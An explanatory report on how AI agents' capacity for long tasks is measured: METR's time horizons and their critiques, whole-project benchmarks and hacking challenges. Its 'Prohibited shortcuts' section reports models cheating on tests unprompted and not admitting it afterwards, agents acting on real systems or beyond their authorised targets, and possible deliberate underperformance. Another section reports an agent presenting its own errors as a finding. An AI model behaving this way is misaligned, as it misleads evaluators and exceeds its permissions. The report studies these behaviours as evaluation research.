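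| Model | Time Horizon 1.0 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 95% confidence interval (1.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170 to 729 |

The older models' horizons mostly fell and the newer ones' rose, which made the recent trend steeper.

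| Models released since | Doubling time, version 1.0 | Doubling time, version 1.1 | Growth per year, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7 times |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The 2019 row is the same in both versions partly because METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and reused their old horizons.

Part of the faster growth therefore comes from the new tasks rather than the models. METR thinks the added tasks have a slightly different distribution of difficulty because it had no strict rule for selecting them. But in both versions, the doubling time gets shorter as the starting date moves later. This is better evidence that progress sped up, although the estimate since 2024 uses fewer models and covers less time.

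Equal ratios between time horizons may not represent equal progress either. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes differed little in difficulty for models, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

### The suite runs out of hard tasks

METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart on 20 February 2026, and its *Progress Report* (2026) for that winter already described the new suite's tasks as nearly saturated.

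In early March, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps the parameters of a fitted curve from becoming extreme. METR (2026) reports that the correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones. An overly strong penalty would produce this pattern because it flattens the curve, and if an agent completes most of the tasks, a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. The original Time Horizon 1.1 figures, including those in the table above, predate the correction.

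Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally, but points to the results on individual tasks. The suite had 19 software engineering tasks that METR estimates would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 completed 14 of them at least once, and four of them reliably.

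The interval is so wide because METR needs tasks that an agent usually fails in order to find the point where its success rate drops to 50%. If the agent completes most of the longest tasks at least some of the time, a handful of results determine where the curve crosses 50%. The lower end of the interval is more certain because the suite has plenty of tasks that are a few hours long.

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours, or about two working days. It also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks, so the chart doesn't show how far the model exceeded that level.

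### The November 2026 update

METR published results from a new suite, TH2, on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested publicly available models on abilities that could speed up AI research. According to the paper's full title, those abilities are also getting harder to measure. TH2 includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the earlier suites, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models did less well on the suite's open-ended tasks, which call for judgement.

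Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had reached a time horizon of about one working week on the timed tasks, and the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports both figures, citing the news site The Information.

A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, means the horizon grows tenfold in a year. This is much faster than the seven-month doubling time in the 2025 paper. But Time Horizon 1.1 had already given doubling times of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024, so the 110-day figure doesn't clearly show further acceleration.

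The new result is also consistent with the last firm point on the old chart. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would have grown from 12 hours in February 2026 to 40 hours by about August. This is only rough support for the trend, because the two horizons come from different tasks and the 12-hour estimate has a very wide uncertainty interval.

Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, because measuring them would have been very expensive. Four attempts at a 40-hour task take 160 hours of skilled work, so timing 30 such tasks would take 4,800 hours, nearly twice the total spent on all the human attempts behind the 2025 paper.

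If every human time were too long by the same factor, every horizon would be too long by that factor, but the doubling time would stay the same. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, uniform errors as large as the typical differences between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tested. An error factor that grows with task length is more serious. If METR's experts judge short tasks correctly but guess 40 hours for jobs that would take 20, the newest models' horizons are twice as long as they should be, and progress looks faster than it is. The reanalysis could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which would cause this kind of error.

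Even so, forecasts based on the older trend now look slow. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was a 24-hour horizon, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours, roughly a working week. After seeing the results for Opus 4.6, Cotra raised the guess to more than 100 hours, well above what METR found in November. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow from 40 hours to a working month in a little over seven months. That would be in 2027, at least a year before the earliest date in the 2025 forecast.

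A horizon of a month is harder to interpret. Cotra argues that long jobs are easier to divide than short ones. Several people can't usefully split the debugging of one failing test, but a month-long software project usually breaks into parts that different people can build at the same time. Agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might then handle much larger projects, with some agents dividing up the work and others carrying it out.

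Cotra doubts this would fully work, because people on a project rely on a shared understanding that written plans don't capture, and dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. A colleague at METR has suggested measuring the calendar time a large team would need instead of the hours one person would need alone. On that scale, a project that a team could split up and finish in a week would count as a week-long task, however many hours of work it contained.

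## How far the scores can be trusted: statistics, human times and shortcuts

METR's curve is based on the assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Going from a 3-minute task to a 6-minute task should therefore lower an agent's odds of success by the same factor as going from a 5-hour task to a 10-hour task. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption on METR's public results for 228 tasks and 26 models.

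### Where longer tasks are hardly harder

Nguyen and Fithian started from a version of METR's curve in which the steepness, *b*, is the same for every model. METR had found in March 2026 that this version predicted unseen results better than its usual one, which gives each model its own *b*. They then changed one part of the formula:

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* *f*(log2(*t*))

Here *f* is a spline, a flexible curve made of short pieces that join smoothly. All the models share it, and the only restriction is that it never falls, since longer tasks shouldn't be easier. If difficulty rose evenly with each doubling of human time, *f* would be a straight line.

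Their second approach adds item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question from the same set of answers. Here the students are language models and the questions are tasks. Each task's difficulty combines the amount expected from its human time, an amount shared with similar tasks, and an amount specific to that task. Two one-hour tasks can therefore differ in difficulty, which METR's formula doesn't allow.

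This approach also accounts for how alike repeated runs are. If the runs were independent and the simpler curve gave the right probabilities, a model's runs on a task would all succeed or all fail in about 60% of cases. The actual share was 83%. Eight runs on one task are therefore much weaker evidence than runs on eight different tasks.

The spline was close to straight over most of its length but nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks in that range were about equally hard for the models whether they took a person 3 minutes or 25, so a small improvement could move a horizon a long way. If the stretch were completely flat, an agent with a 49% chance of success on tasks in that range would have a horizon below 2 minutes, and raising that chance to 51% would take the horizon past 30 minutes.

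Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours is also a tenfold rise, but difficulty increases steadily over that range. With a *b* of 0.6, as in the earlier example, an agent making that jump would have to raise its success rate on 30-minute tasks from 50% to about 88%, and raise the logarithm of its odds of success by the same amount at every other task length.

Nguyen and Fithian checked whether the more flexible curves were just fitting noise by dividing the 79 task families into five groups. They fitted the curves to four groups and predicted the results in the fifth, repeating this for each group. One of their measures, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a success, 0 for a failure). A prediction of 80% scores 0.04 if the agent succeeds and 0.64 if it fails. Both of the more flexible approaches predicted better than the simpler curve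 on all 12 combinations of measure and weighting.

Most of the gain came from six models from around the time of GPT-4, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of their new horizons fall outside METR's original confidence intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are nearly the same, so the correction affects the early part of METR's chart much more than the recent part.

Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential trend. When they plotted each model's estimated ability without converting it to human time, the rescaled points almost matched METR's horizons, with an R² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match. The steady line on METR's chart therefore seems to reflect steady growth in ability on these tasks, even if "human time" is a misleading label for part of the scale. But none of the tasks is longer than 30 hours. Beyond that length, difficulty might level off, which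 would make horizons shoot up, or climb steeply, which would make them stall, even if models kept improving at the same pace.

### Errors in the human times

The human times are least certain for the longest tasks, which matter most for the newest models. When METR (2026) added long tasks for Time Horizon 1.1, the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but the number of those with measured human times fell from six to five.

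METR checked how noisy the human times are by comparing different people's successful attempts at the same task, and experts' estimates with the times people later recorded. It found that 80% of single attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates are within a factor of four. A task estimated at 16 hours could easily take 4 hours or 64.

These errors do not cancel out among the longest tasks, because the tasks with the highest recorded times include many whose times are too high, just as the top scorers in an exam include many who were lucky. Agents complete such tasks more often than tasks that really take that long, so the best models' 50% horizons come out too long. The same errors tend to make 80% horizons too short, because they are more sensitive to tasks that take longer than their recorded times.

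METR tried to estimate the size of this effect by adding more random error to the human times, measuring how the horizons changed, and extending the trend back to zero error. This reduced Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 36%. The method is very uncertain, since adding the same amount of noise sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon. METR could not rule out a true reduction of anywhere from 0% to 60% for the leading models. In a simpler check, METR capped the human times at eight hours, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by 10% to 15%.

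*Against the METR graph* (Witkin, 2026) argues that the human times are biased as well as noisy. METR recruited the 140 people it timed on the HCAST tasks mainly through its employees' professional networks, and some of the tasks were outside their speciality. It paid them $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses. Only the fastest person on each task received the speed bonus, so Witkin argues that most people earned more by working slowly.

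METR accepts part of this criticism, acknowledging on its website that the times probably overestimate how long an expert would take, though it says it asks people to work as quickly as possible. Excluding failed attempts biases the times downward. METR defends the exclusion by noting that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length.

Witkin's most important point is that the recorded times may be inflated more for long tasks than for short ones. Specialists might finish a long task in a fraction of the recorded time, but they could save little time on a very short one. In a January 2026 note on the method's limitations, METR argues that such an error would barely affect the doubling time, because the longest tasks are roughly 10,000 times as long as the shortest.

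A calculation supports METR's view of the long-run trend but not of its latest part. A factor of 10,000 is 13.3 doublings. If the overestimate grew from nothing on the shortest tasks to a factor of four on the longest, two of those doublings would be false, and a seven-month doubling time would really be about 8.2 months. Going from 4 hours to 40 hours takes only 3.3 doublings. If the overestimate doubled over that range, a doubling time of 3.6 months would really be 5.2 months. In its note, METR similarly concedes that errors on long tasks could distort estimates of how much progress sped up in 2025, and credits the point to a colleague, Tom Cunningham.

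One of Witkin's own examples suggests an error in the opposite direction. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent 25% to 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This overhead inflates human times most on short tasks, which would make progress look slower than it was.

Witkin also objects that METR treats the human times as exact when it calculates confidence intervals, and expects proper intervals for those times to be enormous. Individual times are very uncertain, but the random errors partly average out over many tasks. When ErnestScribbler included this uncertainty, the intervals around the models' horizons widened by only 14%. That calculation can't account for any bias from who METR hired or how it paid them.

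### Leaked answers and faulty tasks

A model may also succeed because its training data contained the answer. Witkin identified 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in the original suite. Eleven of the 35 consisted of tasks with public solutions, and ten more consisted of public tasks without public solutions, so models could have seen relevant material for 60% of the identified families.

METR tested how much public tasks affected its time horizons by recalculating them without the 34 public tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, about 15% of the total. Most 50% horizons rose or fell by 5% to 10%. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell by 40%. Nearly all of that drop came from removing the five RE-Bench tasks, which are all public. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one of these tasks, which Opus 4.5 had always failed.

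Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any public tasks, and METR's own simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 also does well on other tasks that involve making code faster or better, as the RE-Bench tasks do. METR suspects the fall mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the result. However, the test may not have removed every leaked task. METR counted 28 of 157 HCAST tasks as public, a much smaller share than Witkin's figure for task families, although METR and Witkin used different definitions and different versions of the suite.

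Some tasks are faulty. For Time Horizon 1.1, METR dropped or redefined about a third of the original tasks, but the new horizon estimates mostly stayed within the old confidence intervals.

Faults in the tasks distort estimates more when the reliability being measured is high. If 2% of tasks are impossible, a perfect agent scores 98%, and its estimated 99% horizon is zero. METR estimates that measuring 99% horizons would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, more than its entire suite contained.

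### A horizon that rests on a few tasks

*How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 blog post by shash42, points out that the leading models' progress in 2025 was between horizons of one and four hours, where the original suite had just 14 tasks. A company that trained its model on similar tasks could greatly increase its measured horizon, even if the model improved at little else.

Adding tasks can narrow the confidence interval. For Opus 4.5, the upper end fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times when METR switched to the larger suite. But Opus 4.6 completed so many of the long tasks that its interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein called such measurements "extremely noisy" in a post quoted by the newsletter Understanding AI.

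Agents' occasional failures on very easy tasks also distort the estimates. METR's curve predicts almost certain success on these tasks, so a few failures flatten the whole curve and lengthen the 50% horizon. METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizons as if it had completed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this made its results strictly better, its 50% horizon fell by about a quarter. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

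| Method of analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Counting every task under 15 minutes as a success | about 9 hours |
| Correcting for noise in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Leaving out the public tasks | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Leaving out the public tasks and correcting for noise | 5 hours 20 minutes |

All these figures are within the published interval, but the last is almost at its lower end. The reasonable alternatives METR tried mostly shortened recent models' 50% horizons and lengthened their 80% horizons. The best single estimate for Opus 4.6 is probably below 12 hours.

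Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because an unusual set of tasks tends to affect every model in the same way. But METR still sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

### Prohibited shortcuts

An agent can also pass a test by breaking the rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published on 21 July 2026, defines cheating as reaching a goal through an action that is outside the task's scope or explicitly forbidden, whether or not the agent intends to deceive. AISI used another language model to check the records of its hacking tests, in which agents search for a hidden string.

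All five models attempted to cheat in some runs, though nobody had prompted them to. The Decoder, a technology news site, lists the rates.

| Model | Share of runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The figure for GPT-5.4 comes from 67 of 475 runs, so chance alone could move it by about three percentage points either way. The order of the three OpenAI models therefore means little. AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and its rate of cheating, and thinks training methods matter more.

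The table shows how often models tried to cheat, not how often cheating produced a false success. AISI reviews the records by hand before publishing a capability score and, as far as it knows, no successful cheating has inflated its published results. But the automatic monitor misses some attempts, so the true rates are probably higher than those in the table.

When asked afterwards, the models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. In some runs, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it. The most persistent attempt to cheat came in a task that AISI had accidentally made impossible, which suggests that faulty tasks can encourage shortcuts as well as distort scores.

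In 2026, some agents also acted on real systems outside the tests they were taking. After one such incident, AISI reviewed 122 runs and identified 19 cases of concern in 10 of them.

A model's time horizon can change greatly depending on how evaluators score the runs in which it cheated. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the Time Horizon 1.1 suite and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the ReAct scaffold. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

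| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

Counting runs in which the agent took a shortcut as failures can understate what a model can do, since the agent might also have been able to do the task properly. Counting them as successes gives credit for work the agent never did. Leaving them out gave METR no results for several of the long tasks that determine the horizon, and the upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work.

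METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from the long-run trend and from benchmark scores shared by OpenAI that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report, but METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

METR believes that a model's rate of cheating depends partly on the scaffold's prompts and the wording of the task. In OpenAI's test of difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol, run without the released product's safeguards, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is almost four times AISI's, probably largely because the tasks and definitions differ. The result for GPT-6 Astra suggests that training can reduce the problem, but a developer's own test does not show that the model would follow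 the rules of every other suite.

An agent could also make a test misleading by doing badly on purpose. METR has improved its automatic monitors to look for this as well as cheating.

### Work that the suite does not cover

In July 2025, METR applied its method to other fields and found that horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at its screen, partly because the models were poor at interpreting images. An agent with a two-hour horizon in software would have had one of one to three minutes on such tasks. The comparison is more than a year old, so the gap may have changed.

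In some fields, the time a task takes humans hardly predicts whether an agent will succeed at it, so a time horizon has little meaning there. METR found a low correlation between the two for questions about videos, and Nguyen and Fithian cite an April 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found the same for a broad range of labour-market tasks. In software, OpenAI found no relationship between the price of a job and a model's success rate on SWE-Lancer, a test built from freelance programming jobs, although the price should roughly reflect the hours involved. METR has no explanation for this result.

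Witkin argues that METR should have based its headline figure on the messier half of its tasks, which are more like real work. No model in the 2025 paper succeeded more than 30% of the time on those tasks, but the models were all released by early 2025, so that result is weak evidence about current ones. The finding that agents improved at a similar pace on messy and tidy tasks is a better answer to Witkin, because it concerns the trend in performance rather than the level.

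Automatic scoring is a harder problem to fix, because companies train their models extensively on tasks that a program can grade, and any test that a program can grade resembles that training. METR accepts that its tasks may therefore overestimate real performance. To avoid the problem completely, it would have to write more realistic tasks than those companies train on. METR also mostly writes tasks that models can't yet do but might manage within a year or two, which could make the suite unrepresentative in other ways.

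Newsroom America reports that, for one of the judgement tasks in METR's November 2026 update, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These two tasks can't show how large the gap is across all such work, but they show that models with a week-long horizon on checkable tasks can still fail at much less well-defined ones.

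### The cost of harder tasks

Adding longer tasks would narrow the confidence intervals, but timing experts on them is expensive. Two attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of expert work. Roughly half of the attempts at the longer tasks in the 2025 paper failed, so getting two successful attempts at each new task could take nearly twice as many hours. At the hourly rates for HCAST, 3,200 hours would cost $160,000 to $320,000, not counting any bonuses or the cost of writing and checking the tasks.

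The delay in preparing a new suite may matter more than the cost. A team might spend six months on it, and if the best horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it more than triples in that time. METR reported a 40-hour horizon in November 2026, so a set of 32-hour tasks would already include few that the best agents usually fail.

More money also would not let METR determine whether an agent with a three-year horizon would need the feedback that an employee gets from a manager. Most projects that take people months require them to work with others, but all of METR's tasks up to January 2026 were self-contained, and none had an agent exchange messages with a person.

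## Benchmarks built from whole projects

Another way to test agents on long work is to give them a few large projects instead of hundreds of timed tasks. The score is how much of the work agents complete, so testers don't need an accurate measure of how long each project takes a person. Depending on the benchmark, either a program or people check whether a project is finished.

### Rebuilding a program from its behaviour

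In MirrorCode, an agent has to write a working copy of an existing program without seeing its source code. The benchmark's 25 programs include file utilities, compression and encryption tools, and interpreters for programming languages. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, developed the benchmark with METR and describes it in *MirrorCode*.

The agent receives the program's documentation, some example tests, and a version of the program that it can run but not read. If the documentation doesn't explain what happens when a user enters an impossible date, the agent can enter one and see what the program prints. It then has to design and write a complete program that behaves the same way. It has no internet access, so it can't look up the original code.

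Epoch AI runs hundreds or thousands of tests on each copy. The copy passes a test only if it prints exactly the same text as the original, so one misplaced space counts as an error. The agent gets credit only if the copy passes every test. The agent can check its work against the visible tests as often as it likes. On average, 34% of the tests stay hidden, which prevents an agent from succeeding by storing the expected answers in a table. Epoch AI scores the copy on a separate system that doesn't contain the original program, so the copy can't call it. When Epoch AI explicitly told agents to cheat, none succeeded.

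Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a program of about 16,000 lines for working with evolutionary trees, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks, or roughly 80 to 680 working hours. At the $50 to $100 an hour that METR paid the people it timed, even two weeks would cost at least $4,000. The best copies passed all but one of the 2,001 tests, which was for a rarely used command. Under the benchmark's rule that is a failure, though Epoch AI considers the result near-perfect.

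Even the low end of the estimate is twice the one-week horizon that METR reported for recent models in November 2026. The two results are compatible because a horizon summarises many tasks, and gotree is a single completed task that Epoch AI picked as an example. The estimate is also rough, since its upper end is more than eight times its lower end.

MirrorCode also suits agents unusually well. An agent can use the original program to answer almost any question about what the copy should do, and the visible tests show which parts are still wrong. Agents recover from mistakes much more often when something alerts them, and few real projects give such complete feedback.

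Models have probably seen some of the original programs in training, because the code is public. Epoch AI screened the programs for signs that models had memorised them. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed to rebuild some that did, which suggests that memorisation doesn't explain most of the results, though it may still have helped.

Progress has been fast. *MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026) reported in April that AI could already do some coding tasks that take people weeks. Opus 4.7 later led the benchmark, solving 56% of tasks (The Decoder, *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*). The developers, quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2026), estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so 56% probably understates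 what the best agents can now do.

Budget size matters a great deal on projects like these. One run on one of the largest programs lasted 19 days and cost $2,600, while many coding benchmarks stop at $1 to $10 per task. Epoch AI's public leaderboard now allows each run 10 billion tokens, 100 times the largest cap in AISI's study of token budgets, but limits it to seven days. The leaderboard uses the 15 larger programs, each in two programming languages, and gives an agent three runs at each version. Its scores are not comparable with those in the original paper, which covered all 25 programs under different limits.

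The scoring checks only what the copy prints, so it doesn't measure whether another programmer could understand or extend the code. The agent also never has to find out what a customer wants.

### A desktop and a command line

*OSWorld2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can use an ordinary computer to do office work, most of which has no existing version to copy. The paper argues that earlier tests of computer use were not realistic, complex or long enough to reveal the limits of the best agents.

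The new benchmark has 108 tasks, and the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, according to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0*. The tasks require an average of about 318 tool calls, compared with about 30 in the original OSWorld, according to Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2*, which collects published scores. A task might involve finding receipts in several emails, entering the amounts in a spreadsheet, and submitting a claim through a web form. The agent works from screenshots, and the scoring compares the final state of the machine with every requirement of the task, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *OSWorld 2.0*.

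Each task has many weighted requirements, so testers can report both an all-or-nothing score and a partial one. The best full-completion rate that Steel.dev lists is 32%, for Muse Spark 1.3, while the best partial scores are above 75%.

If an agent met each of ten requirements 75% of the time, independently of the others, it would complete only about 6% of tasks. The actual rate is much higher, which suggests that failures cluster, so agents meet every requirement on some tasks and miss several on others.

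OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 65.7% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. These are probably partial scores, given how low the full-completion rates are. In OpenAI's simulations of running time, GPT-6 Astra needed about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparisons between companies are less reliable because published scores are based on different step limits, graders and even versions of the tasks.

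On Terminal-Bench, an agent does everything by typing commands. One task in the first version, from 2025, was to add a message to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and then build and start the kernel. An automatic check tested whether the message appeared during startup. The agent could use any method, but it had to get every stage right, because the message would appear only if the modified kernel built and started.

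The benchmark has since reached version 4.0. MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra benchmarks analysis* gives these scores:

| Model | Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.3% |

GPT-6 Astra scored about 21 percentage points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol here, but only 7 points higher on OSWorld 2.0. The tasks are different, so the model may have improved more at command-line work. If the OSWorld figures are partial scores, they could also understate the gain in finished tasks, because GPT-5.6 Sol would already have received credit for unfinished ones. The gap between GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 is too small to mean much, and both companies have since released newer versions.

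### Code that a maintainer would accept

Code that passes a benchmark's tests may still not be good enough for a project to accept. In March 2026, METR published a study in which maintainers of projects from SWE-bench Verified reviewed code changes written by agents. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions. If the same proportion held for a model that scores 80%, maintainers would accept its changes for about 40% of the problems.

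The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so newer ones may do better. They also had no chance to respond to comments, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a rejected change and submit it again. Some of the rejected changes may have needed only small corrections.

Test results and maintainers' judgments differ partly because a test checks whether the software behaves correctly in particular cases, while a maintainer will also have to read and modify the code for years. When METR assessed agents' code as a whole in 2025, the code that fell short had problems with test coverage, formatting and general quality. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) adds that models have trouble working out what a user intends, respecting unwritten constraints, and foreseeing the long-term effects of a change. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, says these weaknesses are why people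 still have to intervene.

Automatic checks can also be too strict, as with gotree, so human review doesn't always lower a score. It lowers scores most when the tests leave out many requirements of the task.

Cognition tries to capture more of those requirements in its benchmark by having maintainers of open-source projects write detailed criteria for an acceptable change. A change that fails any essential criterion scores zero, and other changes earn a weighted share of the points, so a score of 45% doesn't mean that 45% of the changes were acceptable. Version 2.0 has stricter criteria and larger tasks than version 1.1. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average.

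| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |

Opus 5.5 was about 7 points ahead of Gemini 4 Argon on the old version but is 19 points ahead on the new one. Models that score similarly on smaller changes can evidently differ much more on larger ones that have to meet a higher standard. Cognition changed both the size of the tasks and the criteria, so the scores don't show which of the two widened the gap.

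### Tasks from one employer

Epoch AI has also tested whether models could do its own employees' work. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). It judged the results by the standards it applies to its staff, using a list of requirements for each task. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI was willing to automate the task.

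Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to automation, since they may have met mostly the easier requirements. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it.

Some of the mistakes were failures of judgement rather than technical skill. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other language models and set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a major finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style to follow, but still produced a chart cluttered with too much information. Models did better on coding, data analysis and other clearly defined tasks.

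*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a November test of those two models and four others, none of which met the employee standard. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 had recently scored a record 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's overall measure of model ability. Fable 5.1 had scored 166. Despite its higher score, Fable 5.2 did not produce work that Epoch AI would accept unchanged, although a pass mark of 100% can hide a lot of improvement in work that falls short of it.

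The choice of tasks also makes the models look worse than they would on a fixed set. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. If it keeps removing tasks once models can do them, models will keep failing the test even as Epoch AI automates more of its work. The 11 tasks also come from a single research organisation, so they are weak evidence about other employers, whose standards may be lower or instructions clearer.

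### Research projects and judgement

Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests agents on open-ended research with an easily measured result. Agents had to invent a way of training language models that would match the gains from a recent paper they had never seen. The paper's method has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that the agents' best attempts achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, even with thousands of dollars' worth of computing for experiments.

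Matching a published success is a demanding standard, because many human research projects fail and are never published. The comparison also rests on a single paper so far. Still, the result is hard to attribute to strict graders or unwritten requirements, because the agents had to improve a measurable quantity and mostly failed to.

Results are harder to measure in the two judgement tasks from METR's November 2026 update, on which models did poorly. Researchers found none of the models' test designs useful. The standard was high, since a useful design had to offer something to specialists who create such tests for a living. But these specialists are also well placed to notice when a plausible design wouldn't measure what it is supposed to.

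The other task, scoring philosophical arguments, resembles one from September, when METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), a collection of rated conceptual arguments. The model's scores are quick to grade because each argument already has a rating. But the ratings are opinions, so a model can lose points for reasonable disagreement as well as for poor reasoning. Scoring an argument is also a much smaller job than writing one, so the task tests judgement more than long, independent work.

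Models may lag on these tasks because so much of their training uses work that a program can grade. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, is harder to use when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to become clear, as with choosing a research direction. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, was not surprised that models were weak on open-ended tasks and welcomed METR's move towards testing models on them, according to Newsroom America, which cites MIT Technology Review.

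## Hacking challenges with known human times

Hacking tasks are usually easier to score than judgement tasks, where people disagree about what a good answer is, because an attempt to break into a system either works or fails. Security specialists have long run competitions that rely on this clear result. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the organisers put a short secret string, the flag, inside a program, website or encrypted file that has at least one weakness. A player who finds and exploits the weakness can read the flag, and submits it as proof.

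A program can check the answer by comparing two strings. Competitions also record how quickly teams solve each challenge, so testers can get human times without paying anyone. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical example, a login page protected by a password and one-time codes. The agent receives the site's files, which contain a dummy flag, and can connect to a running copy of the site, which holds the real one. It has to notice that the files reveal the password, find a mistake in how the site checks codes, and use both to get in.

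### Cybench and the 11-minute limit

Cybench consists of 40 challenges from four competitions held between 2022 and 2024. Zhang and colleagues measured each challenge's difficulty by its first-solve time, the time the first human team took to solve it. These times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes.

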